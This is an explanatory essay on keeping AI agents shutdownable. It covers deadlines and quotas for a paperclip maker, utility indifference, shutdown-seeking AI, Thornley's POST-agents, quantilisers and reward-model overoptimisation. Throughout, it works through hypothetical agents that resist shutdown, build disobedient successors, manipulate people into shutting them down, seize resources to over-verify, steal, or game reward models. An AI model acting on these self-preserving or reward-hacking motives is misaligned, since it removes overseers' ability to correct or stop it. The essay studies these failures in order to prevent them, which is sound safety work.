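| Plan | Clips by step 1,000 | Clips afterwards | Score if all clips count | Score if only clips by step 1,000 count |
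|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make clips throughout | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Build the factory first | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,001,000 | 1,000 |

The counter works perfectly under both scoring rules, and the agent always stops on time. But if all clips count, the agent still gains from clips made after it stops, so it builds a successor, the factory, to make them. If only clips made by step 1,000 count, building the factory would only lower the agent's score, by 9,000 clips. This deadline also removes the reason to tamper with the counter, because extra steps can't raise the score.

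However, a deadline doesn't discourage the agent from building a successor that would increase the number of clips made by then. Suppose the agent spends b steps building a machine that makes r clips a step, then goes back to making ten a step itself. By the deadline they will have made (10 + r) × (1,000 − b) clips, which is more than 10,000 if r is greater than 10b ÷ (1,000 − b). A machine that takes 900 steps to build has to make more than 90 clips a step to be worthwhile, but one that takes 100 steps needs to make only two. The deadline therefore has to be short compared with the time the agent needs to do anything drastic, and a more capable agent needs less time.

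A date without a counter has a different problem. Every action after step 1,000 scores the same, so a maximiser might do anything, including carry on. A careful designer would use both, with the date to remove the motive to continue and the counter to end the process.

### What has to stop, and what counts as off

Stopping a machine is of little use if its contractors carry on. Tim Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* discusses this problem using the example of a gold-mining agent that resists being switched off because that would slow gold production. A machine's boundary is less clear than a person's, which people usually take to be the skin, because a machine can build other machines and subcontract its work. Someone who tells it to turn itself off may then have to deal with many helpers still trying to finish the job.

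The word "off" also needs a definition. Under one natural definition, the agent scores well only if it takes no positive action after a certain date. This gives it a reason to destroy itself, since that is the surest way never to act again, and doing so might seriously damage its surroundings. Its owners also couldn't use it again.

Tyler's hardest problem is how far ahead the agent should look. If its preferences cover the time after it stops, it has a reason to arrange that time in advance, as in the factory example. If they don't, it has a reason to postpone harm until then. An agent that gives no weight to anything after 2100 won't spend money to keep its waste from leaking in 2101. Tyler compares this with a theory of ageing in which natural selection delays the harmful effects of genes until late life.

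A designer could try to avoid the dilemma by counting clips only until the deadline but counting harms indefinitely. Suppose a clean process makes 10,000 clips by the deadline, and a dirty one, whose waste leaks a year later, makes 10,100. A penalty of more than 100 for the leak would make the agent choose the clean process. However, the agent would then have a reason to leave something behind to watch for leaks. That would also be a successor, with a better purpose than the clip factory but no counter of its own.

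Tyler proposes several remedies. Before the switch-off, the agent should go through a quiet period in which its score depends on not doing any of the things that used to raise it. It is still running during this period, so it can tell its helpers to stop. It should treat machines it has built as parts of its own body and switch them off too, and it should keep track of its contractors and tell them to stop. Designers should define the off state in painstaking detail, and they should frequently switch the machine off and inspect it.

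The quiet period is the best of these ideas because, unlike a counter, it gives the agent a reason to close the factory. Even so, Tyler can only hope that if the agent and its helpers are idle at the switch-off, they will stay idle afterwards. His advice about identity is weaker, because a designer who could list everything the agent might set in motion would already have solved the problem.

Tyler concludes that it is "reasonably tractable" to build a superintelligence that stops at a time its designers have fixed. He doesn't claim that his steps remove all risk, and he expects people to be reluctant to switch off such useful machines. His conclusion assumes, as he says openly, that engineers will be able to give a machine any utility function they choose. If they can, his optimism is reasonable for a machine whose helpers are few and easy to trace.

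### Ten clips, then shutdown

The instruction "Make ten clips, then shut down" doesn't rule out over-verification. A machine that is off can't recount its clips, but it also can't replace a missing one, so the agent has a reason to remove every doubt before it shuts down. The instruction also sets no penalty for taking a long time to do so.

Suppose an immediate attempt has a 0.01 chance of failing. Each round of preparation, such as buying spare wire or testing the machine, cuts that risk by nine-tenths. But each round also carries a 0.0005 chance that somebody switches the agent off before it has made anything.

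| Rounds of preparation | Chance that the attempt fails | Overall chance of ten clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.9900 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.9985 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.9989 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.9985 |

The agent prepares for two rounds and then makes its clips. It stops preparing only because somebody might interrupt it, and without that risk every further round would help. Preparation can also reduce the risk of interruption, so the agent must compare the chance that people interrupt a simple attempt with the chance that they defeat an attempt to take control first. A weak agent does better to make the clips immediately, but a very powerful one might do better to spend centuries fortifying a factory, then make exactly ten clips and shut down as instructed.

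A deadline helps here. If the clips must exist by noon, all preparation has to end before noon.

### Ten clips a day

The effect of a daily quota depends on whether the designer builds it into the agent's score or adds it as a separate rule. Suppose the agent scores a point for every clip that exists, and a separate rule forbids it to make more than ten a day. The eleventh clip would still be worth a point, so the agent can raise its score by exploiting a difference between what the rule counts and what the score counts. If the rule counts objects that leave the machine and the score counts pieces of bent wire, the agent can make one large object that later breaks into a thousand clips. That object uses a tenth of the day's quota and scores 1,000 points.

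The designer could instead put the quota in the score, giving the agent a point for each clip it makes, up to ten a day. If the points and the limit use the same count, the eleventh clip earns nothing, and the agent has no reason to look for objects that earn points without counting toward the limit. The definition of a clip still matters, because the agent may fill its quota with the easiest objects to make that qualify, but a loose definition now leads to at most ten poor clips a day.

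### Limits on both scale and time

According to a 2026 claim, limiting goals in both scale and time can prevent over-verification. The time limit must be either a fixed period, such as the next ten minutes, or a repeating quota.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia has no need to improve her own mind, invent new technology or hoard resources, because these would all delay the milk. Gallow uses the example only to show that such desires are possible. He says it doesn't count against the thesis that an agent is likely to pursue self-improvement, technology and resources as means to its goals.

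In the 2026 argument's corrected version of the example, Sia would certainly fetch the milk first, but she might then use the whole planet to confirm that she had. Suppose a delivery after t minutes scores 1/t, and Sia delivers the milk after ten minutes but thinks there is a 0.001 chance that she didn't. If she didn't, a delivery at minute 20 would score 0.05, so checking and correcting the mistake is worth up to 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. That is very little, but Sia has no other use for her time, and although "as soon as possible" gives her a reason to deliver the milk quickly, it gives her no reason to stop checking afterwards.

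Now suppose the milk scores 1 if it arrives within ten minutes and 0 if it arrives later. After ten minutes, nothing Sia does can fix the delivery, so checking is worthless. The claim is correct in this case, although if Sia delivers the milk after four minutes, she still has six minutes to check it.

It also assumes that Sia knows when the ten minutes are over. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Robinson suggest in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* that goals with a date may be particularly immune to endless checking, but warn that an agent unsure of the time might continue anyway. Suppose Sia thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that her clock is fast and she still has time. Another check is then worth at most 0.001 × 0.000001, or a billionth. The effort penalty that ended the recounts earlier was a millionth, a thousand times as much. So a deadline may leave checking with some value, but so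 little that even a badly set penalty is enough to stop it.

The claim is less convincing for quotas that repeat. Suppose the agent has to make exactly ten million clips every year. It has a reason not to use up the planet on checking, because people might resist and so threaten next year's clips. But it also has a reason to stay switched on indefinitely.

Suppose the agent scores 1 for each yearly quota it fills, and each year there is a 1% chance that the operators switch it off first. It would fill about 100 quotas on average. If it could cut the yearly risk to 0.1% by securing itself, it would fill about 1,000. Even if a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, trying would be worthwhile as long as the chance of success was more than about one in ten. So although the repeating quota reduces over-verification, it gives the agent a strong motive to preserve itself.

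An end date removes most of this motive. If the quotas stop after five years, the agent can expect to fill 4.85 of them without trying to secure itself, and 4.99 if it tries and succeeds. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 97%. So a repeating quota needs a final end date as well as yearly deadlines.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Deadlines suit jobs whose length the designer knows in advance. For other jobs, people need to be able to stop the agent whenever they like, and the agent must not gain by preventing them. Tyler suggests that designers could always keep the value of being off equal to the expected value of being on. He was replying to an objection, which Omohundro attributes to Carl Shulman, that an agent might keep running if it had even a small doubt about whether to switch itself off.

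Stuart Armstrong had a similar idea, called utility indifference, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent is one that doesn't resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. In their model, the agent has a normal goal and a shutdown goal, and a button switches it from one to the other. Let p be the probability that someone presses the button. Let V be the score the agent expects from the normal goal if nobody presses it, and S the score it expects from the shutdown goal if somebody does. The designer adds compensation of V − S whenever someone presses the button:

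Expected score = (1 − p) × V + p × (S + V − S) = V

Suppose V is 500 clips, S is zero, p is 0.01 and disabling the button reduces the total by one clip. Without compensation, the agent expects 495 clips if it leaves the button alone and 499 if it disables it, so it disables the button. Compensation raises the expected total for leaving the button alone to 500, while disabling it still yields 499, so the agent leaves it alone.

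The result no longer depends on the probability p, which also causes the method's problems, because the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, notes that such an agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to a shutdown command. It also makes long-term investments that will almost certainly yield nothing, such as giving up 100 clips today for 200 next month even if its operators are 99% likely to stop it tomorrow.

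A small gain can therefore lead the agent to remove the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on AIs that learn people's goals from their behaviour, gives the example of an agent that finds another use for the button's parts. If the parts are worth one clip, taking the button apart raises V to 501. The paper also examines a naive version of the method, in which the compensation equals whatever the agent would expect once it had reached the button. This gives the agent no reason to go near the button, so if the route past it leads to 500 clips and a detour leads to 501, the agent takes the detour. An alternative is to base the compensation on what the agent would have earned by avoiding shutdown altogether.

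Successors are a more serious problem. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) lists the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause it, build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail the requirement about successors. The formula helps to explain why, because V covers only the case in which nobody presses the button. In that case, obedient and disobedient successors make the same number of clips, so the agent builds a disobedient one if it takes slightly fewer resources to build.

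*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which utility indifference works. People must remain vigilant, caution must not make the agent do worse by its own objective, and the agent must still be able to obey a shutdown instruction, whatever it has done before. An agent that has built disobedient successors may not meet the last condition, so the guarantee may not apply where it is most needed.

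Holtman uses a simulated car factory to show how exact the balance has to be. At the end of the sixth step, people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button. Each petrol car scores 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always scores 1. In each step the agent can make ten cars, or make nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. With these scores, it lobbies for a delay. In one set of simulations, the agent did not lobby when electric cars scored exactly 2 after the press, but it lobbied for a delay at 1.5 and for an earlier press at 2.5.

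Nobody can set such a balance in advance for a complicated world, so Armstrong's method has the agent calculate it when someone presses the button. Holtman's design builds on this method, and he proves that it satisfies all five requirements in a large class of worlds with no forces strong enough to break its safety features. But he reports later finding an agent that met every requirement and was still less corrigible than people would like. Thornley objects that Holtman's agents act as if they were certain never to be shut down, and so have no incentive to stay responsive. Holtman, however, finds that they do protect key elements of the safety layer.

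### Shutdown as the only goal

Goldstein and his co-author Pamela Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, rather than one that balances shutdown against another goal. To make it useful, people put obstacles between the AI and its goal, and remove them when it finishes a task. The obstacles can also act as a tripwire. For example, designers could keep a robot in a locked room with a shutdown button outside the door. If the robot ever learns to get out, it presses the button and shuts down.

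The goal of shutting down has a clear advantage over the goal of making a thousand clips, because the agent can't go on doubting its success once it has shut down. It has to take all its precautions beforehand, though, and if it feared that a failed attempt would leave it no further chance, it might try to disempower people first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block this, so simply trying to shut down would be more reliable. As with the order for ten clips, this is a good reply as long as people are strong enough to resist.

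The main objection to an agent that seeks its own shutdown, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that it would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this matters little, because the AI would then be off and people could start again with another one. But this overlooks the harm the AI might do to get itself shut down. Elliott Thornley observes in *The Shutdown Problem* that an agent could get people to press the button by deliberately doing things they dislike. If a task takes 1,000 steps and a frightening act would make people press the button in one, the agent has a reason to frighten them. The danger depends on how much damage it can do before they respond.

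Goldstein and Robinson also treat manipulation as a "safety tax", a loss of usefulness in return for safety. They suggest that developers could avoid the tax by using shutdown-seeking AIs to test their methods and then deploying AIs with other goals. They accept that the deployed AIs would lack the tripwire. These AIs would also have the usual reasons to resist shutdown, so the testing would have to be very reliable.

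The goal of shutting down has to be specified carefully. An AI that learns to value pressing the button, instead of shutting down, has a reason to disconnect the button so that it can press it again. An AI that seeks a temporary shutdown may set up defences to protect itself while it is off. A goal of permanent shutdown avoids this, but gives the AI a reason to prevent anyone from ever restarting it, as Tyler feared. If people start again with a copy, the designer has to decide whether the copy counts as the same AI.

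### Why the balance is hard to keep

Thornley has proved several theorems that explain why both methods have problems. The first concerns an agent that can change only the probability that someone presses its shutdown button. The agent will prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and cause a press if it prefers what it expects afterward. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

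The next result shows how rarely an agent has no preference either way. Suppose an agent can have a long life in which it earns $2, a long life in which it earns $1, or a short life. A useful agent has to prefer $2 to $1 when both lives are equally long. Suppose its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to either option would make the agent prefer it.

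If the agent is indifferent between the short life and the long life with $1, it must prefer the long life with $2 to the short one, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. If it is indifferent between the short life and the long life with $2, it must prefer the short life to the long one with $1, which gives it a reason to hasten shutdown. It can't be indifferent in both comparisons. With six possible sums for each length of life, the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. Similarly, the agent in Holtman's car factory stopped lobbying at 2 but not at 1.5 or 2.5.

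Making an agent sacrifice something to interfere with the button wouldn't be enough to prevent interference. A useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later. A third theorem shows that such an agent is sometimes willing to make a sacrifice to prevent or cause a press, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked. The request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind ignoring them.

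This is a good reason not to apply the theorem to every agent, but it matters less for an agent that cares only about clips. If its operators ask it to stop because the factory is on fire, it learns that continuing may mean fewer clips, and it may well obey. But if they ask because the factory is poisoning the town, it learns of nothing that would lower its score. Thornley proposes his method for cases like this, in which training has failed to give the agent the values people wanted.

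### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Since complete preferences cause the difficulty, Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. These agents would satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent can prefer the life with more clips when two lives are the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however many clips either contains.

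Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, incomplete preferences are ordinary. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. To train agents to choose at random between lives of different lengths, developers can give them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and make sure they can't remember their earlier choices, so that their best strategy is to choose at random.

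Thornley argues that a neutral agent won't give up anything to make one length of life more likely than another. This is his reply to the worry that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time. He says a competent agent never faces a simple choice between a short life and a long one, because both remain possible whatever it does and only their probabilities change. He compares this to a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

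In his main example, the agent cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one clip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| Action | Clips with an early shutdown | Clips with a late shutdown | Probability of a late shutdown | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses by the last column and resists shutdown. The neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more clip at both lengths, so it allows shutdown, even though it still aims to make as many clips as possible.

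To make the agent useful, Thornley adds conditions which imply that it adds up its expected scores for each length and ignores how its action affects the probability of each length. Suppose it can earn a dollar now or invest and earn three dollars later, if it is still running. Earning now gives it one dollar at either length, a total of two. Investing gives it nothing with an early shutdown and three dollars with a late one, a total of three, so it invests. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing can change their chance of dying at any moment, and who might still save for the future but would see no point in paying for protection. Designers can also adjust the weight of each length so that the agent doesn't invest heavily in a future it will probably never reach, a restraint that an agent with utility indifference lacks.

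The proof that neutral agents don't resist shutdown assumes that resisting would set back their goals at least a little. Thornley thinks it almost always would, because resisting takes time and energy they could use to pursue those goals. He discusses several exceptions, such as a clip-maker that might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. If there were several ways to shut it down, it would be very unlikely to block them all by accident.

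A less obvious exception arises if the agent would learn something about its own abilities by surviving. Suppose an agent that resisted and survived would conclude that it was very powerful, and so would expect ten clips with a late shutdown instead of two. Resisting would then give it a total of ten clips across the two lengths, while allowing shutdown would give it four. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would resist very weakly and rarely succeed. In his example, this weak resistance raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

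Neutral agents may also try to "manage the news", a problem that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent has a chance to earn an extra three dollars, and its operators will probably shut it down early if the toss goes well. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to resist that shutdown. A larger share of its long lives would then follow a good toss, which raises its average earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33. Its average in a short life stays the same, so it makes the arrangement. Thornley points out that the agent must commit itself in advance, because after the toss it would no longer gain by resisting. He expects such commitments to be costly, and a high enough cost would prevent them.

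His answer about successors is only partly reassuring. A neutral agent can easily copy itself, and the copies will also be neutral. To build a capable successor that isn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, and would then face its own problem of making the successor do what it wants. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance. But the argument covers only successors that the agent builds, so it is less reassuring about Tyler's subcontractors, who already exist and have their own preferences.

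Neutrality also makes agents less useful, and Thorstad argues that the loss has no upper limit. He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small mazes, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents became almost perfectly neutral and scored close to the maximum for usefulness, but the score compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for a life of the same length. Suppose a short life yields one coin and a long one yields 100. An ordinary agent and a neutral one would both get perfect scores, even though the first would always press the button and collect 100 coins, while the second would press it half the time and collect 50.5 on average.

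Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing makes it 99% likely that people will shut it down first. An ordinary maximiser would work honestly because it would expect about $100 from honest work and about $3 from theft. The neutral agent steals because theft brings in a dollar more whether the shutdown comes early or late.

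Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about obeying the law as well as about money, and correct other mistakes in the same way. Only its neutrality has to be right the first time, which is an advantage over methods that need the whole goal to be right from the start. But this advantage depends on people noticing each reckless act while they can still repair the damage.

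## Limiting how hard the system optimises

Thornley's neutral agent still looks for the plan with the most clips for each length of life, and most of the other patched agents search just as hard. A patch changes the score, the deadline or the list of permitted plans, and the agent then finds whatever the patch missed. A different approach leaves the flawed objective unchanged and limits how far the agent's choices can depart from ordinary behaviour. Arbital calls this aim mild optimisation. An agent asked to paint one car pink should paint it and stop, because it isn't trying hard enough to do anything stranger. The aspiration-based agents described earlier pursue the same aim by giving up maximisation. The best-known proposal keeps the ranking of plans but makes the agent's choice depend less on it.

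### Choosing at random from a person's better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

To build a quantiliser, a designer first chooses a base distribution, such as the plans a human manager might propose, each with the probability that the manager would propose it. The agent ranks these plans by expected score and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of the plans it kept at random, in proportion to the manager's probabilities.

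The table shows a clip factory where q is 0.1.

| Plan | Expected clips | Manager's probability | Quantiliser's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melt down the town's railway | 50,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Mortgage the factory to build a second | 1,840,000 | 0.0399 | 0.399 |
| Add a night shift | 1,500,000 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Pay for overtime | 1,200,000 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Carry on as usual | 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 0 |

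A maximiser would always melt down the railway, while the quantiliser does so once in a thousand choices and the manager once in ten thousand. The quantiliser's expected output is about 1.68 million clips, and the manager's is about 1.13 million. If q were 1, the agent would imitate the manager. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans that the manager might conceivably propose.

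MIRI describes this as a way to make satisficing precise. A satisficer's threshold left open which acceptable plan it would adopt, and the base distribution settles this. It also prevents most over-verification. Managers almost never use up a county's steel to recount an order, so an agent that draws from their plans will rarely do it either.

### The bound on expected cost

Let D(a) be the probability that the manager proposes plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out the property behind Taylor's guarantee:

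Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

A plan that the agent keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, a plan it discards gets zero, and a plan that straddles the cut-off falls somewhere in between. Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does. It can be any harm at all, including one that the designer never thought of, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

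Quantiliser's expected cost = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (sum of D(a) × c(a)) ÷ q = manager's expected cost ÷ q

The score doesn't appear anywhere in this derivation, so the bound holds however badly the designer specified the goal.

Suppose one in a million of the manager's plans would lead to a disaster, and q is 0.01. The quantiliser's disaster rate is then at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in ten thousand. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected number of disasters is at most one, compared with 0.01 for the manager. If the decisions are independent and the rate is as high as the bound allows, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. An owner might accept that risk if a disaster meant a ruined batch of wire, but not if it would kill everyone.

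The rate reaches the bound only if every disastrous plan is in the top hundredth of the ranking. If disasters were spread evenly through the ranking, the quantiliser would cause them no more often than the manager does. But plans that disregard other people often score well, as the plan for the railway does.

Rare successes are subject to the same limit. Suppose the manager has a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of a brilliant new process. With q at 0.01, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in ten million. Lowering q to one in a billion could make the brilliant plan nearly certain, but the bound on disasters becomes useless once q falls to one in a million. So a quantiliser can make a success likely and keep a disaster unlikely only if the manager was already much more likely to achieve the success than to cause the disaster. A related worry, raised on Arbital, is that if a good long-run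 future is currently very unlikely, a quantiliser would seem to aim for something short of it.

### What the guarantee assumes

Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee. Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden cost of the manager's plans averages at most 1. If an agent always picks a plan that the manager proposes one time in a thousand, that plan could have a hidden cost of 1,000, and the manager's average would still be 1 if the other plans had none. The guarantee therefore depends on the largest factor by which the agent raises the probability of any plan. For a given limit on that factor, the agent gets the highest expected score by raising the probabilities of the best plans by the full factor and dropping the others, as a quantiliser does. A contributor to the online discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the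 work, because the idea of staying close to a safe policy is already common in training.

The theorem also counts against a simpler design, in which the agent maximises its score plus a bonus for behaving as people do. According to the forum post *When to use quantilization*, such an agent tends to settle on a single plan, whose hidden loss could be arbitrarily large.

Carey writes what people want as the sum of the explicit score and a hidden part. Carey assumes that a good teacher may forget to mention a requirement but will show it in demonstrations, so the hidden loss of the demonstrated plans averages at most some amount k. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantiliser's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. In the factory, that is about 1.68 million clips minus 10 × k for the quantiliser, and 1.13 million minus k for an agent that imitates the manager. The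 quantiliser therefore has the better guarantee as long as k is below about 62,000 clips, and above that imitation is better.

Hidden benefits undermine the guarantee. Suppose half of the manager's plans have a hidden benefit to the town of a million, and the other half have a hidden harm of a million, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful half produces more clips, a quantiliser with a q of 0.5 picks only harmful plans. Carey finds that when hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation has any guarantee. If only the harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating, not from anything in between.

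*When to use quantilization* describes the conditions that would make a real task suitable for the method. Doing slightly better than a human must be enough, and people must convey everything important through either the score or the demonstrations. The AI must not make huge unseen benefits rarer, and the better plans must score high enough to justify departing from imitation. For fully autonomous work with effects far into the future, the post treats unlimited hidden effects in both directions as the more realistic assumption, which leaves imitation as the only option.

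Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores. In one, a car was meant to climb a hill to a finishing line but was scored on how far right it was, so a maximising agent stayed on the hill on the right. In another, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilisers had a better true score than the maximiser on all three tasks. However, the strictest quantiliser was clearly better than plain imitation only with the robot, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and the pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. These results support quantilising as a protection against a bad score, but they are much weaker evidence that it improves on copying people.

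### Where the ordinary plans come from

The bound compares the agent with a manager whose exact probabilities the agent never has. Carey's agents had only a sample of recorded games and learned to imitate the best of them, and both the sampling and the learning add error. Suppose an imitation model proposes a particular disastrous action once in ten thousand times, when real managers would propose it once in a million. With q at 0.01, the limit on the probability of that disaster rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. Such errors are hard to notice because a developer would have to look at many thousands of proposals to find even one disastrous one. In the discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a participant who favours risk-averse AIs liked the idea of a quantiliser but said that how to train one was an open problem.

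A quantiliser's safety depends more on its base distribution than on the random draw. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about power-seeking applies to quantilisers with a uniform base, which gives every outcome the same probability. A uniform base doesn't favour ordinary plans, so a quantiliser that uses one has the same weakness as a satisficer that picks at random. With the same cut-off, a quantiliser that draws from the plans people would propose could be safe, provided that those plans are nearly always harmless.

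A base distribution of human actions also includes human faults. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If one in twenty of a manager's normal decisions injures someone, a quantiliser with a q of 0.1 might injure someone half the time.

### Many choices in a row

Over 10,000 separate decisions, the expected harm adds up, so the total is still at most 1/q times the manager's. The limit is much weaker for harm that takes several steps. Suppose that seizing the local power station takes ten moves, each of which a manager would make one time in ten. The manager would make all ten once in ten billion times. But if each move scores higher than the alternatives at its step, a quantiliser with a q of 0.1 makes all ten with certainty. The seizure becomes ten billion times as likely because the factor of ten multiplies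 at each step.

The designer could avoid this by having the agent choose a whole sequence of actions at once from the sequences a manager would follow. The bound then applies to the complete plan, so the power station is at risk at most once in a billion times. But the agent can then improve on the manager only once for the whole plan, instead of at every step. The forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for repeated decisions that assumes the harm from each decision is independent of the others. Its algorithm's running time stays manageable as the problem grows, so computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The independence assumption excludes the power station case, though, because no single action there does any harm on its own.

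A satisficer has no reason not to build a successor that maximises, which would remove the restraint completely. MIRI argues that quantilisers differ because maximising may be a good way to reach a threshold without being a good way to quantilise. If delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantiliser will rarely do it. Arbital considers this the key idea in the proposal, since a quantiliser isn't as free as a satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximiser.

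How much protection this gives depends on how likely the manager is to launch a maximising program. If a manager would do so one time in a hundred million, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 would do so at most one time in a million. But people do build AI agents and tell them to get the best result they can. If one manager in a thousand would launch such a program, the quantiliser might do so a tenth of the time, because the plan would probably rank near the top. The designer would have to remove such plans from the base distribution, which brings back the difficulty of defining them.

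### Goodhart's law in trained language models

Developers of language models already use a close relative of the quantiliser, best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, and a separate program scores them and keeps the best. An answer can be chosen only if it is among those n, so any given answer is at most n times as likely to be returned as it would be if the model wrote only one. This is the quantiliser's bound, with n in place of 1/q.

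The scoring program is usually a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. They can also use it for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. In both cases the reward model is a proxy, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, commonly quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, answers with high scores tend to be good. Strong optimisation then pushes the language model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length or a confident tone dominate the score.

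Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements is expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one this model scored higher as preferred. They used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the large model, which they called the gold standard.

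They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the optimised model's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantiliser that keeps the top hundredth has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats when n is 100.

Gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following formulas fitted the curves:

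Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the original model, α sets how quickly R rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The two methods have different values of α and β. The table applies the best-of-n formula with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
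|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these values, a developer should stop at about 147 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 is no better than choosing the best of six, although its proxy score is far higher. In general, the best-of-n formula peaks at half the value of d at which its gain falls back to zero. For the reinforcement learning formula, the corresponding fraction is 37%.

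Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both reduced over-optimisation, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

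Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, then on average the true reward rises half as much as the proxy, but it keeps rising. For it to fall, the proxy's errors must grow in the region the search is moving towards.

The experiment was limited because its gold standard was itself a model and all the models belonged to the GPT-3 generation. KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to achieve a similar result. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change could transform its behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence.

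### When a stopping point is provably safe

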